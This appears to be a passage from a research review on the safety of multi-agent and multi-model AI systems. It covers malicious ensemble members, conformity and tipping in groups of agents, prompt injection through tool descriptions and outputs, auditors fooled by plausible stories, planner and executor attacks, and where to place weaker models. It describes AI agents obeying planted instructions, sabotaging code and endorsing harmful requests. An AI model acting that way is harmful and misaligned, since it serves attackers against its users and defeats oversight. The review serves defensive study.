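| Router using a language model | 56.8 | 36.8 | 57.6 | 42.0 |
| Router using a graph network | 61.3 | 16.8 | 73.8 | 26.0 |
| Debate | 29.8 | 20.0 | 65.3 | 61.1 |
| Feedback | 29.6 | 14.8 | 66.7 | 38.3 |
| Average of next-word scores | 49.9 | 45.4 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| Contrast between best and worst model's scores | 51.9 | 52.1 | 56.5 | 22.0 |
| Merged weights, keeping only models that help | 44.4 | 43.0 | 53.5 | 53.0 |
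| Merged weights, trimmed | 54.9 | 52.9 | 49.5 | 52.3 |

The graph router's CocoNot score fell by almost three quarters when the malicious model was added. It could have fallen by at most a sixth if the router had sent that model one request in six and otherwise carried on as before. The router must have sent the malicious model far more than a sixth of the requests, or begun to choose badly among the other models. The averaging claim may still hold for the shares of requests that the router actually assigned, but a builder who assumed equal shares would have greatly underestimated the drop.

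Averaging the models' next-word scores kept each model's influence small, and so did the merging method that drops any model that doesn't help. These two methods are the closest in the study to a true average, and they were among the safest. But they usually require models with the same architecture or vocabulary, which rules out most combinations of commercial models. The comparison also slightly favours these methods, because the researchers couldn't test them with the model whose activations they had altered, and that model did some of the worst damage to the routers.

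The scores are noisy, and some rose when a malicious model joined, which is hard to explain except by chance or quirks of the tests. When five models from different families replaced the five Qwen models, a malicious member lowered the GSM8K score in five of eight settings, so the harm isn't limited to one family, though it didn't appear in every setting.

Several malicious models did more damage than one, and they did more when they were all malicious in the same way than when they differed. This may be because, as with honest voters, models that make the same mistake reinforce one another.

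The researchers tried two kinds of defence on the routers and the text-based methods. In one, the system protected itself, for example by letting its members vote out a suspect model or having the router fall back on its second choice. In the other, an outside model scored each member's first answer and excluded the lowest scorers. The defences restored 95.3% of the original performance on average, and the outside model did better than self-protection. On CocoNot, they restored only about 89% on average and about 75% in the worst case.

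Part of the recovery probably didn't come from countering the malicious models. With a supervisor, the debate system scored 36.5 on CocoNot, compared with 29.8 before any malicious model had joined. Excluding the lowest scorers seems to have removed some weak but honest models too. Applying the same defence to the all-honest system would show how much of the gain came from removing them.

### Models that read one another's answers

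An unsafe model has only one vote, but if the models discuss the question first, it can also change how the others vote. The textbook account treats discussion as averaging, in which each participant moves part of the way towards the opinions it hears. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested this account on eight small open models in 73,080 exchanges. The models sometimes adopted a view more extreme than any they had heard, or moved away from the other agent's view. In simulations based on these exchanges, groups running on four of the eight models gradually became confident that false claims were true.

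The agents' connectivity explained almost none of the differences in where the groups ended up. Dhayalkar attributes the outcome mainly to each model's own drift and the wording of the messages, and says the share of agents that never change their position also predicts it.

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) studied a task closer to real work. Twelve agents, all running on Llama-3.1-8B, met in random pairs and decided whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. Each agent remembered its last five meetings and was told it would earn points for matching its partner. After 15 honest rounds, the researchers replaced some of the agents with ones that always dismissed the alert.

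The honest agents dismissed a borderline alert about 53% of the time with no committed agents in the group, 61% with two and 69% with six. With six, the group dismissed it 84% of the time, compared with the 76% expected if the honest agents had stayed at 53%. Simple averaging therefore underestimated the group's dismissal rate, because it counts the committed agents' own choices but not their effect on the honest agents.

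The share of committed agents mattered more than their number. When half the agents were committed, the honest agents' dismissal rate was 69% in groups of 12, 68% in groups of 24 and 67% in groups of 48.

Testing one agent alone predicted the group's behaviour poorly. An isolated agent found two alerts almost equally suspicious, but their dismissal rates in honest groups were 28 percentage points apart. The group's ordinary behaviour did predict the effect of an attack. Magistrali and Shani used the honest rounds to measure how an agent's choice depended on the number of dismissals in its memory, then forecast the honest agents' dismissal rate with two, four and five committed agents. Each forecast was accurate to within one percentage point. Forecasts for the larger groups were within five points, though usually too high.

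A clear rule gave much better protection than the model's own judgement of a borderline case. When the instructions forbade dismissal because a record was missing, honest agents dismissed the alert 1.1% of the time. With six committed agents who also argued for dismissal, the rate rose only to 4.9%.

### Groups that tip

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found a more abrupt change. Fifty agents running on the same model each held one of two opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. At each step, one agent saw a list of the other agents' opinions and chose its own. The researchers repeated this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

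Let m be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The chance that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed one curve:

P = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h is the model's own bias towards the first opinion. If β is above 1 and the bias is small enough, the group has two stable states and can stay in the one that goes against the model's preference. This condition held for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% with GPT-5-mini.

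The same curve predicts how many stubborn agents are needed to switch a group from one state to the other. The next table shows its predictions for 50 agents with β at 1.5 and no bias, when most of them start with the opinion opposite to that of the stubborn agents.

| Stubborn agents added | Regular agents who end up agreeing with them |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 5 | 93% |

A bias of 0.1 against the stubborn agents' opinion would raise the number needed from five to ten. Chance can make a real group tip with slightly fewer or more stubborn agents, so *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) defines the critical fraction as the smallest share of stubborn agents that tips the group in half of the runs.

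De Marzo and colleagues found that predicted and observed tipping points agreed well. In some cases, stubborn agents could tip the group when they made up less than 10% of it, but the main example took a far larger share. With Gemma 3 27B, 35 stubborn agents shifted 50 regular ones on a question about gender, and the new opinion persisted after the 35 left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

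Magistrali and Shani saw no such lasting change. Their groups returned close to their earlier average once the committed agents were gone, whether the pressure had lasted five rounds or 30. There was also no sign of a sharp threshold in how many groups switched to dismissal. As the number of committed agents rose from one to six, 0, 0, 2, 4, 2 and 4 out of four groups switched.

The two results are compatible. A group can have two stable states only if, at some level of group opinion, a small shift in that opinion moves each agent's expected choice by more than the shift itself, a ratio above 1. In De Marzo and colleagues' formula, the maximum ratio is β, which was often above 1. Magistrali and Shani estimated a maximum of 0.90 in the alert task, with an uncertainty range from 0.78 to 1.02. Below 1, agents amplify the pressure on them, but the group has only one stable state. The set-up may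 explain the difference, since De Marzo and colleagues' agents saw everyone's opinion at once and had no evidence to consult.

A threshold fits neither the weakest-link claim nor the averaging claim. If the group were as unsafe as its worst member, the first stubborn agent would have been enough to change its opinion. If the group's safety were the average of its members', each new stubborn agent would have had a similar effect, but in the table the first four add nine points in total and the fifth adds 77. Even after the five leave, the opinion of the remaining 50 stays at 93%. Two groups with the same members can therefore behave in opposite ways because of what happened earlier, and a formula based only on the members' separate failure rates would give the same result for both. To find this problem, a tester would have to start the group from the wrong answer and see whether it recovers.

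None of these studies measured tipping in a mixed group, because every agent in a group ran on the same model. *Indirect tipping* (2026), which studied populations of up to 10,000, also used a single model per group. Mixing models would give members different values of β and h, and the cheapest model may not be the easiest to sway. De Marzo and colleagues found that more advanced models followed the majority more closely, so replacing a weak member with a stronger one could make a group easier to tip.

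## How the role given to each model changes the answer

To apply the weakest-link claim, a builder has to identify the least safe model, but there may not be one. Suppose the builder of the contracts assistant has two models. Model A rarely helps with harmful requests but often obeys instructions planted in files, while model B often helps with harmful requests but rarely obeys planted instructions. A is the less safe choice for reading files, and B is the less safe orchestrator, because the orchestrator decides what to do with the user's request. Swapping their roles therefore changes the system's safety, even though the models are the same.

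### Rankings that change with the threat

Real models do change rank in this way. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 12 models on four benchmarks. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.10. Four unrelated rankings would score 0.25 on average, so a model's rank on one benchmark was practically useless for predicting its rank on the others.

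Grok 4.20 had the worst score of the 12 models on AgentHarm, where the user asks for something harmful. It scored 0.74, compared with 0.06 for Claude Opus 4.6. On AgentDojo, which plants instructions in the material an agent reads, Grok had the best score, 0.40, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored 1.00, the worst possible.

Those two scores of 1.00 should be read with some caution. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which attackers succeeded against the slightly older Claude Opus 4.5 in only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, the lowest rate of any model. The highest was 8.5%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models and attacks differed from those behind the 1.00 scores, but a gap this large suggests that a "prompt injection" score depends heavily on the particular attacks and on how the testers count successes.

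In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Youting Wang (2026) asked whether one agent-safety benchmark could substitute for another. In R-Judge, a model reads the record of an agent's run and judges whether the agent behaved safely, which is roughly a verifier's job. AgentHarm tests how the model behaves when it is the agent. Across 18 models, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.02, so the model that behaves best isn't necessarily a good judge of other agents. Even the R-Judge score is a doubtful guide to choosing a verifier, because answering "unsafe" every time earns 0.690, which beat five of the 21 models with valid results.

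With only seven models, the same correlation was −0.64, which would have looked like a trade-off between judging well and acting safely. This calls for caution about other negative correlations from small groups of models. In the 12-model comparison, for example, models that resisted planted instructions tended to misbehave more in pursuit of a target, but the correlation of −0.53 wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. There is stronger evidence for Wang and Mannby's trade-off between resisting forged documents and resisting bare assertions, because it covers 18 models.

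Rankings agree much better when two tests measure the same failure. Across 19 models, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a separate set of harmful requests that used jailbreaks, wording designed to get past a model's refusals. A safety ranking can therefore be informative if it covers one kind of failure, though a more determined attacker may still change the order. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that Llama models looked robust against plain harmful requests but failed at least several times as often when testers added jailbreaks. Claude models remained robust.

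The ranking also depends on where an attack enters. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by putting the same malicious text either in a tool's output or in its description, which tells the model what the tool does. Moving the text changed the order of 44.9% of all pairs of models, compared with about half if the ranking had been shuffled at random. Still, each model tended to be weaker in the same location across tasks. The location that was riskier for a model on three sets of tasks was also riskier on a fourth set 76.9% of the time. An orchestrator that plans from a catalogue of tools mostly reads descriptions, while a reader mostly reads outputs, so a model may be a safe choice for one role and a poor choice for the other.

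Models can rank differently for different harms, even under a single kind of attack. In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) hid malicious instructions in tool descriptions and ran 32 test cases five times on each of eight models. The table shows the attack success rate for three of the models, all of which have since been superseded.

| Harm | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet | Qwen3 32B |
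|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised commands | 98% | 96% | 15% |
| Bypassing permissions | 100% | 98% | 48% |
| Misusing files | 100% | 64% | 96% |
| Average over all six kinds of harm | 99.7% | 89.7% | 72.3% |

On average, Qwen was safer than Sonnet, but Sonnet would have been the safer choice for an assistant that handles files. The 32 cases are spread over six kinds of harm, so each figure is based on only a few cases, but the differences between 15% and 96% are too large to dismiss.

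### When a more capable auditor is easier to fool

Liu, Holz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Capability Paradox* that replacing a weak auditor with a stronger one can make a system less safe. In their systems, a worker audited each request and reported to a manager, which decided whether to carry it out. This worker is close to a verifier, except that it checks a request rather than another agent's output. The attacker hid a harmful request inside a plausible story from the relevant line of work, without the planted commands that filters look for.

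The experiment combined 12 manager models with seven worker configurations in 42,000 trials, an average of 500 for each combination. As the workers became more capable, the average attack success rate rose from 18.4% to 63.9%. The highest rate was 94.4%. A builder who chose the auditor by capability tier would have made attacks about three and a half times as likely to succeed.

Liu, Holz and colleagues attribute this mainly to confident wording. A more capable worker was more likely to interpret the story as a legitimate case and say so firmly, and the manager took the firm endorsement as a reason to act. They tested the explanation with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. Let a be the effect of a worker's capability on the certainty of its report, b the effect of certainty on attack success among equally capable workers, and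 c the total effect of capability on attack success. In the simplest version, the share that runs through certainty is:

Share = ab / c

In a setting with 14 workers, the share was 74%. If that is right, making all the reports equally confident would shrink the link between capability and attack success to about a quarter of its size.

The 74% comes from a setting that Liu, Holz and colleagues call "Worker-Only", which apparently had no manager to persuade, so it doesn't prove that confident wording persuades managers. For the full system, where the analysis covered just six workers, they claim only an effect in the same direction. Capability varies only between workers, so the 47,807 recorded interactions still cover a small sample of models. A simpler explanation may be that when a worker treats the story as true, it both approves the request and writes confidently, which would make the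 confidence partly a sign of the mistake rather than its cause. To separate the two, an experimenter could give managers the same verdict in confident and hesitant wording. Sun and colleagues did something similar with warnings and found that the wording had a very large effect on the next agent.

Pairing workers with different expertise cut attack success from 52.8% to 2.0% with a negligible effect on ordinary tasks, while instructing workers to be more careful didn't reliably help. The pairing result is the most practical finding in the paper, but it isn't further evidence for the confidence explanation, because a second opinion from a worker with different blind spots should help regardless of what caused the first worker's mistake.

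The drop is also larger than independent mistakes would explain. If one worker is fooled 52.8% of the time and its partner 18.4% (the average at the low end of the capability range), both should be fooled on about 10% of attacks. Perhaps the two workers tend to be fooled by different attacks, or their disagreement makes the manager more cautious.

*Why Upgrading Your AI Auditor to a Smarter Model* (2026), an AI-generated podcast about the paper, reports that the pair consisted of DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and that both had to approve a request. It says that a different small model, Mistral-Small, blocked about as many attacks but reduced legitimate work by 26 percentage points because it refused nearly everything. It also reports that nobody tried to design stories that would fool both members of the pair. The podcast is not a reliable source. For example, it describes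 a rise from 20.6% to 94.4% as nineteenfold, when it is less than fivefold. But its account of Mistral-Small raises a problem for anyone copying the defence, because adding a weak model doesn't automatically provide a useful check.

### Planners and executors in PEAR

In *PEAR*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied both the planner's and the executor's model. They ran 84 ordinary tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel and office work on 23 planner–executor pairs, and repeated each experiment five times. Both models in each pair came from the same developer.

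The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed by three sets of model pairs, with a weaker model taking over each role in turn.

| Stronger and weaker model | Stronger in both roles | Weaker executor only | Weaker planner only | Weaker in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano | 70.2% | 71.8% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.4% | 40.8% | 33.8% | 29.6% |
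| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 76.2% |

The other 11 pairs never had a planner weaker than the executor.

| Planner | Results with each executor |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 68.1%, GPT-5-mini 69.4%, GPT-5-nano 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.2%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 69.0%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 80.6%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 84.9%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 79.3% |
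| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 77.4% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that a weak planner does more damage than a weak executor. The GPT results clearly support this, since the weaker planner led to a loss of 21.5 points and the weaker executor to no loss. With Gemini, both changes led to losses, 30.6 points for the weaker planner and 23.5 for the weaker executor. The DeepSeek results show no clear difference, perhaps because the two models are close in ability on these tasks.

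A stronger executor didn't make up for a weak plan. With GPT-5-nano as the planner, GPT-5-mini did worse as the executor than a second GPT-5-nano did. The prompts help explain this, because the planner had to specify every step, including the tool and its inputs, and the executor was told to follow those steps exactly. An executor with more freedom might repair a bad plan, so the result may depend on this division of labour. In He and colleagues' document tasks, the reader's ability mattered more than that of the model that wrote the answer.

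Memory also mattered more for the planner than for the executor. Giving the planner a memory of earlier steps raised performance by about 11 to 34 points over a system with no memory. Adding memory for the executor made little difference except in two Gemini systems, where it raised performance by about ten points.

These results concern capability. Dong and colleagues also ran two sets of safety tests. In one, the user directly made 120 malicious requests for harmful actions, private information, or work that would exhaust the system's resources. The table compares the attack success rates with performance on ordinary tasks.

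| Planner and executor | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful actions | Privacy leaks | Exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini | 69.4% | 81.0% | 73.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-nano | 72.3% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano | 71.8% | 85.0% | 75.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles | 64.2% | 87.0% | 69.0% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.0% | 93.0% | 80.5% | 84.5% |
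| Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles | 64.4% | 83.5% | 73.5% | 73.0% |

According to the paper, pairs that do better on ordinary tasks are also easier to attack, probably because they follow instructions better. The privacy results fit this claim within both model families, but the harmful-action results fit it only loosely. Each family has only three pairs, and their performance differs by a few points, so chance could produce much of the pattern.

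The paper also describes the more vulnerable pairs as the stronger ones, which doesn't match the models in them. In both families, the best-performing pair used a less capable executor than another pair with the same planner. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano under GPT-5, or Gemini 2.5 Pro with 2.5 Flash under Pro, raised attack success by 1.5 to 11.5 points across harmful actions and privacy leaks. Based on capability tiers alone, these results could suggest that a weaker executor makes the system less safe. Most of the increases are small compared with the measurement uncertainty, so neither interpretation is secure.

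Some of the rates are hard to interpret. A few of the harmful requests, such as one to change an account's password, could come from the account's real owner, so a system that obeys them isn't clearly at fault. One exhaustion test counted any run longer than 60 seconds as a successful attack, so a slow model could fail it without doing anything wrong.

In the other safety tests, attackers inserted text into either the messages between agents or an agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) while the system worked on an ordinary task. GPT-5-mini planned for GPT-5-nano in one system, and Gemini 2.5 Flash filled both roles in the other. The table gives success rates for attacks aimed at a harmful action.

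| Where the attacker's text entered | GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's first input | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| The planner's instructions to the executor | 60.6% | 85.4% |
| The executor's report to the planner | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| The planner's system prompt | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| The executor's system prompt | 70.9% | 85.2% |

Attacks on the planner generally succeeded more often than attacks on the executor. Dong and colleagues sensibly explain that once an attack gives the planner a malicious goal, that goal shapes the steps the executor has to follow. The GPT system's results can't show how much of the difference is due to the role, because its planner and executor were different models. The Gemini system's results can. In that system, attacks on the planner had success rates between zero and about 11 percentage points higher, except for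 privacy attacks through system prompts, where the gap was larger (76.8% for the planner and 63.2% for the executor).

The two main findings don't establish that a weak planner is also the most dangerous place for an attack, because PEAR tested no attacks on systems whose planner was weaker than the executor. Switching to a weaker planner while keeping the same executor lowered the success rate of direct malicious requests in three of four comparisons on harmful actions and privacy. The exception was harmful actions with the GPT models, where the success rate rose from 82.5% to 85.0%.

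### Spotting a deception and carrying it out

These results seem to conflict with Wang and Mannby's finding that weaker readers are more easily misled. They can all be true, because skill can help a model notice that something is wrong, and it can also help the model do what the attacker wants. Suppose a model spots the deception with probability d, and is able to carry out or convincingly endorse the request with probability e when it doesn't. Then:

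F = (1 − d)e

A more capable model usually has a higher d, which lowers F, and a higher e, which raises F. The result depends on which changes more. The values of d and e below are invented to come close to the measured rates, so they illustrate the explanation but don't test it.

| Task | Model | d | e | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files with signs of forgery | Weaker | 20% | 95% | 76% |
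| Reading files with signs of forgery | Stronger | 99% | 100% | 1% |
| Auditing a plausible story | Weaker | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Auditing a plausible story | Stronger | 30% | 90% | 63% |

Repeating a false name from a file takes almost no skill, so e is high for every model and the difference comes from d. Wang and Mannby's readers had a genuine record to compare against, whereas the auditors in Liu, Holz and colleagues' study had to judge a story by how plausible it sounded. Greater knowledge of the field made it easier for the auditors to write a convincing approval, and may also have made the story sound more familiar.

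Wang and Mannby's results support this explanation. Opus 5 usually accepted a lone forged document, which Llama-3.1-8B rarely did, but Opus resisted most of the flawed forgeries when it had other records to compare them with. If the podcast is right, Llama-3.1-8B was also the weak auditor that resisted the stories so well. Neither study ran a direct test, which would give the same strong and weak auditors the same story, with and without a record that contradicts it.

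Other experiments also show that a lack of skill can protect weak models. *ToolHazard* (2026) exposed agents to malicious content in their tools' environment. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed more ordinary tasks than any other model tested and was also the easiest to attack. The small Qwen3-4B was less affected, which the paper attributes to its weaker ability to follow instructions. Liu, Tang and colleagues similarly say that Qwen3 32B sometimes "failed safely" because it couldn't follow the attack's several steps. It still completed 98% of the users' own requests, so a model can be protected in this way and still perform well on everyday tasks.

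Sabotage also takes skill, and in McAllister and colleagues' coding pipeline, larger models did more damage. When the engineer ran on the smallest Qwen model, with 0.8 billion parameters, the system solved 23.2% of the problems whether or not the engineer was malicious. Larger models were also better at fixing the damage, so a larger model was the better choice for the role that cleaned up afterwards but the worse choice for a role an attacker might take over.

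As even cheap models become able to do whatever an attacker asks, e approaches 100% for every model and only d matters. A higher d may already be making newer models slightly safer. *ToolHazard* found that attacks generally succeeded less often against newer generations than against their predecessors, but still often enough to be a serious problem. In the public competition, models with higher scores on a graduate-level science test tended to be slightly harder to attack, but the correlation of −0.31 could easily be due to chance.

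A builder can also raise d without changing the model, by supplying evidence that could contradict the attacker or a rule that doesn't depend on how convincing the story sounds. The podcast reports that the link between capability and vulnerability was about half as strong in medicine as in the main tests and absent in finance. It suggests that formal approval procedures gave the auditors in those fields definite requirements to enforce. A rule that every amendment must have a registration number would help the contracts assistant in the same way, at least until a forger learned to supply one.

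### Where to put the weaker model

Builders usually want to know where a cheaper model would do the least harm. That depends partly on whether the model's warning can stop anything. *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (2026) tested a software-release pipeline with five agents on five models from three providers. The work began with a technology chief's confidence that if one agent was compromised, "the others will verify." The paper found that claims of authority did the most to get the attacker's code released, and that agents could check a release without acting on what they found. Using five different models wasn't enough to make verification effective.

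Weak models can still be useful as verifiers, especially in groups. In *HeteroGuard*, Chen, Cai and Zhang had weak models judge whether answers from five target models were harmful. They tested all 20 possible three-judge panels from a pool of six. For several target families, mixed panels raised fewer false alarms than panels that used only one model. The researchers recommend such panels for choosing which answers need closer review, not as a complete safeguard.

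An orchestrator's chance of correcting a bad worker also depends on which reports reach it. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, the orchestrator could see the safer subagent's response in 65.6% of tasks with the agent software OpenCode, 51.3% with Pi and 20.0% with OpenClaw. Yet the risky subagent controlled the action about equally often, in 19.7%, 20.7% and 22.2% of tasks respectively, so seeing a safer answer evidently wasn't enough to make the orchestrator follow it.

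In the table below, "weaker" means in a lower capability tier. "No direct test" means that none of these studies measured the failure by changing only the strength of the model in that role.

| Role of the weaker model | What it can see | What it can stop | Failure to expect | Evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The whole request and the workers' reports, but often not the files | The whole task, if its refusal is binding | Poor plans that a stronger worker can't repair. No direct test: giving an attacker's goal to the workers | Dong and colleagues found losses of 21.5 and 30.6 points in two of three families. In tests by Liu, Wang and colleagues, compliance with harmful requests changed with the planner | Moderate for task performance. Weak for refusals, because the agents had no tools and the planners didn't differ clearly in tier |
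| Reader | The files, including planted ones, but often not the purpose of the task | Nothing directly, but it can put a warning in its report | Accepting a forgery that a careful reader would catch, or leaving out the warning signs | Wang and Mannby recorded 75 errors in 180 with Haiku reading for Opus, and none with a second Opus | Strong for detectable forgeries in a file store. The weaker model may be safer when it has nothing to compare |
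| Tool-using worker | Its own subtask, the tools' descriptions and their outputs | Its own actions, though another worker may take over after a refusal | Carrying out a harmful step, or failing at it through lack of skill | A weaker executor slightly raised attack success in Dong and colleagues' tests. Under a Sonnet orchestrator, Ding and colleagues found less harm with the small UI-TARS than with Sonnet | Weak and mixed |
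| Verifier | The work or request it checks, and the source if the system supplies it | Any later step, if its verdict is binding and comes in time | Approving work it hasn't inspected, or missing an error that takes knowledge to spot | Liu, Holz and colleagues found weaker auditors safer against plausible stories. In *PolicyGuard*, a small verifier with a checklist gave about half the gain of a full-size one | Moderate, but the better choice of model changes with the task |
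| Aggregator | The other agents' reports, and the source only if the system supplies it | The final answer, but not actions already taken | Repeating a confident false report, as strong models also do. No direct test: weighing conflicting reports in a real product | In Wang and Mannby's chain, Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong on 96.0% of questions and Opus 5 on 95.3%. With the source, neither made an error | Strong for a simulated chain with one report and a short, genuine source |
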